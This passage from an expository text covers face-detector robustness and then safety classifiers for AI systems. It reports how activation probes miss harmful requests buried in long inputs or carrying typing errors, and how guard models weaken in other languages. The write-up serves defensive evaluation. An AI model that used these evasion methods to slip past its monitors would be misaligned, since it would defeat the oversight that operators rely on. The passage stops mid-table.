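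The alternative is to estimate the angle first. In 1998 Henry Rowley, Shumeet Baluja and Takeo Kanade used one neural network to estimate the angle of any face in each window, then rotated the window upright and used a second network to detect faces. Jones and Viola (2003), in *Fast Multi-view Face Detection*, also estimated the angle, but rotated the detector instead of the image. They trained detectors for faces at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, each on the same 8,356 faces rotated to that angle. Rectangle features can be rotated by 90 degrees without loss, so each detector works in four orientations, and the three together cover all 12. Jones and Viola also had to invent a diagonal feature, built from four overlapping rectangles, because the existing features were not accurate enough on tilted faces.

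They trained a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no checks, here on rectangle features, to choose among the 12. The tree picked the right orientation for 76.6% of faces it had not seen in training. The system misses far fewer than 23.4% of faces, because a scan covers each face with many overlapping windows, which gives the tree several chances to pick correctly. On a standard test for tilted faces, with 223 faces in 50 pictures, the system found 89.7% of the faces with 221 false alarms. Rowley's system had found 89.2% with the same number of false alarms.

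Jones and Viola also ran all 12 detectors on every window. This took 0.66 seconds per picture instead of 0.14, and at most settings it found slightly more faces for the same number of false alarms. Rowley had expected trying every angle to produce more false alarms, but he had compared systems at single settings that were not equivalent. So for tilted faces, estimating the tilt mainly saves time and doesn't make the detector more accurate.

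### Size, position and the cost of trying everything

The detector already handles differences in size and position by scanning the picture with windows of 12 sizes. The largest is about 279 pixels across, nearly the full height of a 288-pixel picture. Each window is 1.25 times the size of the last, so a face between two sizes differs from the nearer one by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12. The detector must therefore tolerate faces up to about 12% too large or too small for the window.

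Scaling the picture works only for large faces. A face 12 pixels across is too small for the first window, and enlarging it to 24 pixels quadruples the number of pixels without adding detail that the camera didn't record. *Object Detection in Computer Vision*, a review of current methods, lists very small faces and heavily covered ones as still difficult for today's detectors. The encyclopedia entry doesn't mention this lower limit when it advises scaling the picture.

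Trying everything also gives the classifier more chances to be wrong. A full scan covers about 577,600 windows per picture, so the 200-feature classifier's rate of one false alarm in 14,084 windows came to about 41 false alarms per test picture. To average one per picture, it would need a false positive rate of one in 577,600. Scanning 12 rotated copies of each picture would raise the count to about 6.9 million windows and require a rate 12 times lower. A rate measured on single windows is little help in judging a system that scans unless the developer also states the number of tries. The same is true of a safety classifier that reads a long text in pieces.

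A user would see somewhat fewer than 41 false boxes, because the finished program merges overlapping detections into one box by averaging their corners. Viola and Jones also tried a coarser scan, with larger steps and a larger starting window, which covered 18.9 million windows, a quarter as many as the finer scan. They note that larger steps tend to lower the detection rate slightly and also reduce false alarms.

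Viola and Jones also trained three detectors on different non-faces and kept only the detections on which at least two agreed. With ten false alarms on the test pictures, voting found 81.1% of faces, compared with 76.1% for the single detector. At 167 false alarms, voting was no better. The gain was limited because the three detectors tended to make the same mistakes.

### Turned heads

A photograph of a face in profile still contains enough information to label it as a face, and a program can estimate which way the head is turned. But stretching, shearing or rotating the flat picture cannot bring the far eye into view, and a detector that compares two eyes with the bridge of the nose does not work with only one.

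Jones and Viola therefore added detectors rather than altering the image. In their informal experiments, a single classifier for all poses had appeared "hopelessly inaccurate". They trained a new detector on 2,868 hand-cropped faces looking right, plus slightly tilted copies, and mirrored its features to get a detector for faces looking left. Each covers the range from a three-quarter view to a full profile, so together with the frontal detector they cover upright heads from one profile to the other.

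The new profile detectors were less accurate than the frontal one. On 208 pictures with 355 profile faces, they found 70.4% of the faces with 98 false alarms and 83.1% with 700. On a different test set, the frontal detector had found 92.9% of the faces with 95 false alarms. A slower system by Henry Schneiderman and Takeo Kanade found 92.8% of the profile faces with 700 false alarms, so a higher detection rate was possible on these pictures. Adding a detector extends the set of inputs that a system can handle, but a validity statement needs a separate entry for profiles because the frontal error rate doesn't apply to them.

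### Covered faces and the error floor

When a scarf covers half a face, the camera doesn't record the pixels behind it. Correction can still be possible, since the detector usually finds a face whose mouth is hidden. The missing pixels matter only if the label depended on them, and a short calculation shows how much they matter.

Let $t$ be the departure and $t(x)$ what is left of the input $x$ after it, in this case the picture with the scarf. Let $p$ be the probability that there is a face, given $t(x)$. A rule that answers "face" is wrong with probability $1-p$, and a rule that answers "not a face" is wrong with probability $p$. The best any rule can do is to pick the likelier answer, so its error on that picture is the smaller of the two numbers. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

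$$\text{error floor}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min(p,\,1-p)\bigr],\qquad p=\Pr(\text{face}\mid t(x)).$$

No classifier that works from $t(x)$ alone can have a lower error rate, however much data or computing power went into it.

Suppose a test set has 100 windows, half of them faces, and a program can check for two clues, a dark band where the eyes should be and the shape of a mouth:

| Clues in the window | Faces | Non-faces | Fewest possible errors |
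|---|---|---|---|
| Dark band and mouth | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark band only | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mouth only | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 31 | 0 |

With both clues visible, the floor on the error rate is 6%. If the mouths are covered, the program can only separate the 52 windows with a dark band (48 faces and 4 non-faces) from the 48 without one (2 faces and 46 non-faces). It makes at least 4 errors in the first group and 2 in the second, so the floor is still 6%. If the eyes are covered instead, it can only separate the 62 windows with a mouth (46 faces and 16 non-faces) from the 38 without one (4 faces and 34 non-faces). It then makes at least 16 errors in the first group and 4 in the second, so the floor rises to 20%.

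The mouth did carry information in this example. Among windows with a dark band, seeing a mouth raises the probability of a face from 92% to 98%. But "face" is the better answer either way, so losing the mouth doesn't increase the error rate. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that processing an input never reduces the minimum achievable error rate, and adds that a process can lose information without increasing it.

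The lighting correction can still help a real classifier, although *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) concludes from the same mathematics that "there is no benefit in pre-processing the data". The theorem concerns the best possible classifier, and real ones usually have a much higher error rate. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves that preprocessing can lower the error of a classifier that learns from examples. In its proof, the processing reduces the input to fewer dimensions while keeping the two classes as far apart as before, which makes classification easier.

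A correction can therefore lower a classifier's error rate to the floor, but no further. Developers rarely know the floor, because calculating it requires the true value of $p$ for every input. They can get an upper limit by asking people to label the damaged pictures without seeing the originals. People can't get below the floor either, so if they mislabel 8% of the pictures, the floor is at most 8%, allowing for sampling error. A detector that misses half the faces in the same pictures could then be improved a lot.

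The floor can mislead when the target is rare. If one window in 100,000 holds a face, a program that never reports a face is wrong only once in 100,000 times, so the floor can't be higher than that even if every picture is black. The example avoids this by making half the windows faces. In practice, a developer would use a balanced sample or weight a miss much more heavily than a false alarm.

### Filling in what the camera missed

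Image generators can now fill in the hidden part of a face or an object, often convincingly, but this adds no new evidence about what was hidden. The program uses only the visible part of the picture and what it learned from other pictures in training. If a scarf covered a different mouth, or hung on a coat stand with no face behind it, the visible pixels could be the same, and so would the part the program fills in.

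*GraspHOI* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing people and the objects they hold from a single photograph. It acknowledges that filling in the hidden part of an object from one view "predicts a plausible continuation rather than recovering unobserved ground truth". The method leaves the visible part of the object unchanged and uses the generator to fill in only a small region where something could be blocking the view.

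In the example with covered eyes, suppose a program paints a dark band into every window that shows a mouth. The detector then accepts all 62 of these windows, including 16 that don't contain a face, and misses the 4 faces without a visible mouth. It makes 20 errors in total, which equals the floor.

Prior knowledge can still help a classifier that lacks it. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) tested this by completing pictures of partly hidden objects before giving them to CLIP, a general-purpose image classifier. Without completion, CLIP named 34% of the objects correctly, and only 21% when the visible part was in several pieces. Completion improved its results, presumably because CLIP had learned mostly from whole objects and the completed pictures looked more like them.

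Sometimes it helps to remove pixels instead. *OASIC* (2026) reports that when models had to tell closely related kinds of object apart, patterned obstructions lowered accuracy far more than plain grey ones. A grey patch hides just as much, so the extra errors came from the pattern misleading the models. The method finds the obstruction, paints it grey, estimates how much of the object it covers and picks a model trained for that amount. This removes the misleading pattern but can't recover the hidden part of the object. On a score that combines accuracy across all levels of covering, the method gained 18.5 points over training directly on covered pictures.

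### Choosing a remedy

Correcting the input is one of five possible responses to a departure:

| Remedy | What changes | When it can work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the input | The picture | The departure passes all three parts of the test | Computing time, and more false alarms if the program tries many values |
| Add a detector | The system gains another classifier | The label survives, but no correction brings the input back within the classifier's tolerance | New training data and a separate error rate |
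| Retrain | The classifier | The label survives and somebody can collect labelled examples | Error rates on other inputs may get worse |
| Record more | The evidence | Another frame, angle or sensor shows what the first one missed | Equipment, time or the subject's cooperation |
| Abstain | The answer | A program can recognise the departure | Somebody else has to deal with the case |

Retraining can work very well. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) describes a collection of video from cameras worn at work, in which a program has to blur every face for privacy. Many of the faces are small, already blurry, partly hidden by tools or seen from above at the distorted edge of a fisheye lens. A detector trained on about 1,000 hours of this video found 87.7% of the faces in a test set of 1,336. RetinaFace, a widely used detector, found 29.8% at the same rate of false alarms, one for every five frames. Retraining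 did not require anyone to undo the original blur or distortion, and it is hard to see how anyone could have corrected all these problems at once.

Retraining a detector for one kind of image can make it worse on others. *InfantFace* (Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues, 2026) adapted a face detector to newborn babies in hospital, whose faces are often behind tubes, tape and goggles. Its main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faces found with the share of detections that are right. The score rose from 0.87 to 0.96 on the babies but fell from 0.96 to 0.83 on CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs. It rose slightly on another public collection. A developer who retrains to remove one restriction therefore has to measure the other restrictions again. Adding a second detector doesn't change the first one's error rates, but the combined system produces the false alarms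 of both.

Only recording more can lower the floor, because it replaces $t(x)$ with a record that contains more evidence. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) applies this to objects behind obstructions such as foliage. When the object moves relative to the camera, each frame shows different fragments of it. The method estimates the motion, aligns the frames and averages them. If every frame showed a random tenth of the object, 22 frames would together show about 90% of it. In the paper's tests, with 90% of the object covered, CLIP correctly identified 70.0% of the objects from the averaged image. The method used no trained generator, to reduce the risk of inventing details.

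The RoboCap program similarly tracks each detected face forwards and backwards through the video, so it still blurs a face that the detector misses in one frame if the neighbouring frames show where it is.

If none of this is possible, the program may still be able to detect that something is wrong. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) estimates a pedestrian's distance from a single camera in two different ways, and treats disagreement between the estimates as a sign that something is covering the person. Given one heavily covered pedestrian and one fully visible one, the method gave the covered one the higher score about 91% of the time. It can't recover what is hidden, but knowing that a pedestrian is covered is useful because the detector in that experiment missed 27% of largely covered pedestrians, compared with 3% of visible ones. However, the 91% figure includes only pedestrians the detector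 had found, because the method has nothing to score when the detector misses someone completely.

### Uncorrectable by which classifier, and from what evidence

Whether a covered face can be detected depends partly on the detector. In *Human face localization and detection in highly occluded unconstrained environments*, Alashbi, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 3,826 faces of women wearing the niqab, a veil that hides at least half of the face and sometimes nine-tenths or more. Five existing detectors found between 7% and 21% of the faces. A detector trained on such pictures found 1,631, or 42.6%, and a larger share of its detections were correct than for any of the other five. It did so by making better use of the visible pixels, since no correction had restored the hidden ones.

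In a smaller experiment, Alashbi and colleagues changed what the training boxes contained. The detector found 201 faces and raised ten false alarms when the boxes were drawn tightly around the face, but found 261 and raised one when they also included parts of the head, neck and shoulders. A veil hides most of the face, but other parts of the photograph can show that somebody is wearing it, and a classifier that uses only the face can't use that evidence. The lowest achievable error rate can therefore be much lower for a whole photograph than for a tight crop of it.

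"Covered" is therefore a poor condition to state without more detail. *A Comprehensive Review of Face Detection Techniques for Occluded Faces* (Thaher, Mafarja and colleagues, 2025) describes two common scales. On the first, covering is heavy when it exceeds 30% of the face. The second is based on how many of four regions (eyes, nose, mouth and chin) are hidden, with one or two rated weak, three medium and four heavy. A mask over the nose, mouth and chin would probably be heavy on the first scale and is medium on the second. Covered eyes and a covered mouth are both weak on the second scale, although Viola–Jones usually misses a face with covered eyes and finds one with a covered mouth.

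Whether a departure can be corrected therefore depends on the classifier and on the *input channel*, the means by which evidence reaches it, such as one still picture, a tight crop or a video. Replacing the classifier can help if the input still contains enough information to determine the label. If it doesn't, as with an overexposed face or a chatbot request whose text gives no sign of its purpose, only a different channel can supply what is missing. An entry for Viola–Jones could say that the 2004 version, given a single still picture, usually misses faces with covered eyes, and that no adjustment to the picture is known to help. Without the version and input channel, a reader might take the entry to apply to every detector.

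## Testing a correction: long inputs, typing errors and languages in safety classifiers

The three-part rule helps a developer judge whether a correction could work. Whether it does work on a particular safety classifier takes a test.

### The before-and-after test

The tester needs harmful and harmless inputs that meet every validity condition, and sets the classifier's threshold on separate, similar inputs, then keeps it fixed. The tester measures the miss rate and false positive rate on the original inputs, again after altering them to violate a condition (for example, by adding typing errors), and a third time after applying the correction to the altered inputs. Running the correction on the unaltered inputs is also useful, because if it is applied to all traffic, most of the inputs it processes won't need it.

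The share of the damage that the correction repairs is

$$R=\frac{e_{\text{departed}}-e_{\text{corrected}}}{e_{\text{departed}}-e_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

where each $e$ is a miss rate. If typing errors raise the miss rate from 5% to 25% and the correction brings it down to 9%, then $R$ is 16/20, or 80%. But a "correction" that made the classifier flag everything would score 125%, so $R$ means little without the false positive rates. The threshold has to stay fixed for a similar reason. Lowering it always catches more harmful inputs, and a tester who resets it along the way can't tell how much of the improvement came from the correction.

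Some verdicts also change by chance. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) controls for this well. It tests *guards*, models that approve or block each step an AI agent wants to take, by translating only the user's request and leaving the rest of the record byte-for-byte identical. It also includes a placebo, which adds a space at the end of the request and removes any double spaces. One guard, the open model gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo. Without the placebo, a tester could easily have attributed that many changes to whatever departure was being tested.

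### Probes on short and long requests

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each *token* (a word or part of a word). The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini did when instructed to judge each request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google drew on this work when it put probes into Gemini.

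The simplest design is a linear probe. It turns the activations $x_j$ of each token into a score, using learned weights $w$, and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j.$$

An *attention probe* takes a weighted average instead. The weights depend on the activations, so the probe can learn to count some tokens much more than others.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. They also kept long inputs out of the validation data, which they used to set thresholds, and included them only in the final test. They made the long inputs by surrounding short requests with computer code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks were all under 10,000.

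The threshold for each probe was the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. A false alarm on an ordinary harmless request had a weight of 50 and a miss had a weight of 5, because real attacks are very rare and false alarms would annoy a great many users. With one validation set of each type, the rule minimises

$$\frac{50\,\text{FPR}+5\,\text{FNR}}{55},$$

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. One extra percentage point of false alarms is therefore acceptable only if it removes more than ten points of misses. (False alarms on harmless questions about security had a weight of only 2, but the validation data contained none.)

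The attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. The linear probe missed 13.69% and 99.13%. A developer who published only the results for short inputs would have had no reason to suspect the higher miss rates on long attacks, since both probes flagged few harmless inputs of either length.

### How averaging hides a short passage

Suppose a classifier averages its scores over all tokens, with a threshold of zero. A harmful passage of 200 tokens scores +3 per token, and harmless text scores −1. With 600 tokens of harmless text around the passage, the average is exactly zero, and any more harmless text takes it below the threshold. At 900,000 tokens in total, the average is −0.999, compared with −1 for an input with no harmful passage. In principle some threshold still separates the two, but a tiny variation in the harmless text's scores would be larger than the difference.

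Attention delays the problem. If the probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the 200 harmful tokens make up 92% of the total weight in an input of 2,000 tokens. In an input of 900,000 they make up about 2%, and the score falls to −0.91. The weights have to add up to one however long the input is, so the harmless tokens win by sheer number. (Kramár and colleagues say in one passage that the attention probe over-flags long inputs. In their results it flagged none of the harmless ones and missed most of the attacks.)

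The design they chose for further experiments averages only over short windows. For a window of ten tokens ending at position $t$, it computes

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. The probe slides the window along one token at a time and keeps the highest $\bar v_t$. In the example, any window inside the harmful passage scores +3, whether the rest of the input runs to 600 tokens or 900,000. Ten tokens are only a few words, but the activations at each one also reflect the text before it, which the language model has already read. A window on activations therefore contains more context than a window cut out of a picture.

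This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long inputs. It isn't a pure correction, because Kramár and colleagues trained a new probe with the windows in place, although they used only short inputs. A purer test is to train a probe in the usual way and then change only how it combines the scores. They did this twice:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short inputs flagged | Harmless long inputs flagged |
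|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, switched to the peak of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, switched to the highest single tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Windows of ten tokens, trained that way | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

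In both cases the switch removed nearly all the misses on long attacks, so $R$ is above 100%, but it also made the probes flag far more harmless long inputs. An attention probe that flags 44% of long documents would be useless to anyone who works with them, and the miss rates alone would not have shown this problem.

The windowed probe missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, but this doesn't show that length makes attacks easier to detect. Kramár and colleagues built the long attacks from a different set of requests, which may have been easier to begin with. A stricter test would have used longer versions of the same short attacks. The test was also fairly small. The appendix gives differing counts of long attacks, but the percentages fit a total of 231, which would mean that the windowed probe missed seven and that the upper limit on its miss rate is about 6%.

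### What the maximum costs

One probe that kept only the highest single-token scores caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82.14% of the harmless long inputs (667 of 812). It flagged only 1.12% of short harmless inputs, so the results on short inputs did not reveal the problem.

The cause is probably the same as in the face detector's scan, where more tries give more chances of a false alarm. As a rough approximation, if each position has an independent chance $p$ of exceeding the threshold, a harmless input with $N$ positions triggers a false alarm with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. This reaches 82% at 900,000 positions when $p$ is only about one in 520,000. At that rate, an input of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 0.2% of the time, which is too rare to stand out in a test on short inputs. The windowed probe's 1.23% corresponds to a $p$ of about one in 73 million. Neighbouring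 tokens are far from independent, so these figures give only a rough sense of how low the false-alarm rate per position must be for long inputs.

Windows reduce false alarms because a token's neighbours also count towards the score, so one odd token can't produce a high score alone. The effect appears in another of the study's probes, which Kramár and colleagues trained with windows and then scored in two ways. With windows, it flagged 1.0% of harmless long inputs and missed 5.19% of long attacks. With the highest single-token score, it flagged 6.53% of the harmless inputs and missed none of the attacks.

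The 82.14% figure is partly bad luck. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest error on the validation data. Some of the maximum-based designs varied a lot from one start to another, and because the validation data contained no long inputs, the researchers could not tell which probes would over-flag them. They left long inputs out on purpose to see how well the probes would generalise. A developer who only wants a working product can add harmless long inputs to the validation data and use them when choosing the threshold.

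Kramár and colleagues did not completely fix their weights in advance either. They first gave misses a weight of 1, then changed it once, to 5, after seeing very high miss rates. They report results under both weights. With the weight of 1, the windowed design missed 16.71% of short attacks and 9.96% of long ones, and flagged 0.37% of harmless long inputs. Windows dealt with length under either weight, but the miss rate depends heavily on a judgement about how bad a false alarm is.

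Language models that read the text directly can also have trouble with length. When instructed to judge requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones, while the cheaper Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. A "short inputs only" condition would be sensible for Flash Lite but unnecessary for Flash.

The windows helped much less with multi-turn conversations, where the windowed probe still missed 26.25% of the harmful ones. Inputs designed to evade detection remain hard for every classifier in the study.

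### Training on long inputs instead

An attention probe that was also trained on long inputs missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long inputs. Both error rates were slightly lower than the windowed probe's, and the change in training required no new design. Its weighted average error across all nine tests was 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the windowed probe, but this gap is small relative to the study's wide error bars.

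But the training cost 22 times as much. A linear or attention probe needs the activations for every token, and the activations for a full set of million-token inputs don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the researchers had to write special software to move the data in and out.

The difference in training cost may not be a good reason to prefer windows for a developer who trains one probe and uses it for a year, because even 22 times the cost of training a small classifier may be affordable. The multiplier matters a great deal at the scale Kramár and colleagues were working on. They trained 100 copies of each design and ran an automated search through roughly 2,500 designs, in which a language model proposed changes and a program scored them. The best design from the search missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long inputs. But the search used some long inputs to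 score the candidates, so its result is weaker evidence that a probe developed without any long inputs can handle them.

### Typing errors near the point where a probe reads

Some probes read the activations at a single token, usually the last one in the user's message. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that ordinary typing errors can make such a probe miss harmful messages that the language model still interprets correctly.

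A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was trained to separate malicious messages from harmless ones. The data were 168,440 texts from 29 public collections. At a false positive rate of 1%, about three small edits per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word or replacing a question mark with a full stop, reduced the share of malicious messages that the probe detected from 97.4% to 85.4%. The miss rate therefore rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%.

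A measure that ignores the threshold barely registered the change. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr(s_{\text{harmful}}>s_{\text{harmless}}),$$

leaving ties aside. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. The "curve" in the name plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. With the typing errors, the probe's AUC went from 0.998 to 0.9925. Most harmful messages still scored above most harmless ones, but a classifier that may flag only 1% of harmless messages works at one end of the curve, and the damage was there.

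Moving the threshold did not recover the loss. David and colleagues measured the 85.4% after resetting the threshold to give 1% false positives on the misspelt messages. This differs slightly from the before-and-after test, which would keep the old threshold and report both error rates. Harmless messages scored a little higher on average when they contained errors, so at the old threshold the probe would probably have flagged more than 1% of the misspelt harmless messages.

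The reason for the failure also suggests a correction. If we picture a token's activations as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, a typing error turns the arrow at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees. The change falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. When David and colleagues changed "France" to "Crance" in a question about its capital, the activations at the end of the message turned by 44 degrees, but the model still answered "Paris". The probe was reading right next to the error, where the change is largest.

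David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message, read the activations at the end of it, and then discarded it so that it wouldn't affect the model's reply. They retrained the probe at the new position. It detected 98.65% of malicious messages with typing errors and 99.26% of those without, so the correction helped on both. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

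Training the original probe on misspelt messages worked less well, bringing detection back to 93.84%. It also requires guessing which errors people will make. Adding text avoids this because it relies only on the distance between the error and the reading point.

Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point when errors were concentrated near the end. When David and colleagues put an error in every second word, a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while attention and maximum-based probes lost just under four points. Averaging had made the Gemini probes miss a few harmful tokens in a long text, and here it left the probe unable to discount the many damaged ones. A condition such as "up to three typing errors" would be too vague for either type of probe, because the position of the errors matters as much as their number.

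Heavy typing errors can also change what a message means. David and colleagues used another language model to compare 594 pairs of replies to clean and misspelt messages, and it classified 94.6% of the pairs as responding to the same request. Some of the remaining cases may reflect a change in the correct label rather than a mistake by the probe.

### When the data come from somewhere new

The detection rates above come from a test in which every collection contributed to both the training data and the test data. David and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving one collection at a time out of training. Only seven of the 29 collections contain both harmful and harmless texts, which are needed to calculate the AUC. On those seven, the average AUC of the five probe designs fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, even on text without typing errors.

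At a false positive rate of 1%, the linear probe now detected 38.9% of malicious messages. The added text raised this to 47.2%, but it no longer reduced the drop in detection caused by typing errors, which was 3.5 percentage points without the added text and 4.5 with it. This is partly because detection was sometimes already too low to fall much. On one collection, the probe detected only 0.5% of malicious messages even without typing errors. On another, typing errors lowered detection from 93.5% to 85.4%.

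These figures also overstate performance, because David and colleagues reset the threshold for each collection. With a fixed threshold, all five designs flagged at least 97% of the messages in one collection of 2,500 harmless conversations about using software tools. A developer who had tested only for typing errors would have corrected the smaller problem. The validity statement for this probe should list the sources of its data before any condition on spelling, and should present the 98.65% as a result for those sources.

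### Translating text before classifying it

Text in another language can differ much more than misspelled text from what a classifier was built to handle. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares safety classifiers by their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts found with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. On a collection of toxic prompts in many languages, WildGuard, which centres on English, scored 93.9 out of 100 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. PolyGuard, which was built for 17 languages, scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic.

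Training on more languages clearly helps, but the results can be uneven. One of the classifiers in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) was trained on 17 languages but misses 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. Other developers report covering as many as 119 languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that the training data for such classifiers rely substantially on machine translations of English examples.

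An overall accuracy figure can hide these failures. *SingGuard* (2026) observes that some classifiers look accurate outside English because they flag very little. Similarly, a program that never reports a face looks accurate when faces are rare.

The effect of language also depends on the model. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated requests into five languages, the guards that missed significantly more attacks all had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The detection rate of the worst of them fell by 7.4 percentage points when the request was in Amharic. Several mid-sized guards instead blocked more harmless steps. Typing errors in the request made little difference to most of these guards, which read text rather than activations.

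The best guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts in every language, and also when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request. Its stability is therefore no evidence that it would cope with a translated request when the verdict depends on the request. The averages for other guards hide large changes on individual instructions. On one instruction about finding a hotel, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps, rising to 92% when the request was in Turkish.

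The obvious correction is to translate everything into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, compares this with classifying the original text, using collections of abusive and toxic comments in 17 languages. Translation beat the best off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of the 16 languages where the comparison was possible. It beat classifiers trained on the same collection as the test in only three of seven. A selection of the AUCs shows how much the answer varies:

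| Language | Off-the-shelf classifier | Classifier trained on the same collection | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | None available | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | None available | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | None available | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | None available | 0.49 |

Translation is a good default for Ukrainian, but a poor choice for Russian if the purpose-trained classifier is available. Besides being trained on Russian, that classifier had the advantage of training on comments from the same source as the test, and the results of David and colleagues suggest how much this can help.

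Telugu counts as a win for translation, but an AUC of 0.49 is no better than chance. The same is true of the wins in Kannada, Malayalam and Tamil. The comments in all four languages come from one collection, as do those in Hindi, where both methods also scored below 0.5. Since both methods did worse than chance in all five languages, the cause is more likely to be the labels or the data than the languages themselves. Neither method reached 0.5 in Hebrew either. If we leave out these six languages, translation won in nine of the remaining ten.

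The comparison also favours translation because *Translate, then Detect* reports the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, chosen on the test data, and translation had more combinations to choose from. With the same classifier on both sides, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages, so its advantage is probably real, though somewhat smaller than it looks.

The larger gap for a validity statement is that the study reports no miss rate or false positive rate at a fixed threshold for these comparisons. A translator could shift all the scores down without changing the AUC, and a classifier with a threshold set on English originals would then miss more of the comments it should flag. The study also has no measurement from before the departure, because the comments differ between languages.

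Translation fails the three-part rule when it loses the information that decides the label. Slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent in English, and people who write abuse online also mix languages and disguise their spelling. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some of the toxic comments, which are the texts the classifier is meant to catch. Further training on translation removed the refusals in the cases people checked by hand and improved the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly ones with plenty of text on the web. Translation in general also helps those languages most, so it may widen the gap between them and the languages with the least protection.

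A developer can check whether a translation has lost meaning by translating it back. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a method for building training data that translates English examples into another language and back, then compares the safety labels of the original and the returned text. Different labels mean something went wrong along the way, but the translation may still be bad when the labels match, since the same classifier assigns both and could make the same mistake twice.

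The benchmark in *HaloGuard 2.0* contains 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages, so a tester could use it to compare a classifier's errors before and after translation. The tester could fix the threshold on other English examples, measure both error rates on the English and Hindi versions, then translate the Hindi versions into English and measure again. But many of the conversations were originally in English, and machine translations from English are probably easier to translate back than text originally written in Hindi. To find out how well the correction works for Hindi speakers, the tester would also need requests that Hindi speakers wrote themselves.

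## What correcting the input cannot restore: missing context, changed policy and new subject matter

Even a perfect translation of a request would not show who sent it or why they wanted the answer. It also would not help if the operator had changed its rules since the test, or if the classifier had learned only from chat messages and the text were a log of an AI agent's actions. In all these cases the text is complete and legible, so there is nothing in it to correct.

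### The same words from different people

Someone who asks an AI system to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI gives this example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered honest work. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude mentions questions about child predators' tactics, which could come from an abuser or a worried parent. Requests like these are called *dual-use*.

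Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same request, and 50 of them have a harmful purpose. A classifier that works from the text alone gives all 1,000 requests the same score. It can allow every request and miss the 50 harmful ones, or block every request and refuse 950 people who meant no harm. Blocking 40% of the requests at random would stop about 20 harmful ones and refuse about 380 harmless ones.

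The lowest error rate the classifier can reach here is 5%, by allowing everything. That sounds much better than a 100% miss rate, but allowing everything also means missing every harmful input. Blocking everything is better only if a miss does more than 19 times (950/50) as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

Facts from outside the text can separate some of these people. Suppose that 40 of the 50 harmful requests come from accounts with a suspicious history, and so do 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Suppose also that 600 of the harmless users would complete an identity check, while only two of the harmful ones would get through it. These figures are invented, but they show how the options compare:

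| Rule | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Cost if a miss counts as 10 refusals | Cost if a miss counts as 50 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
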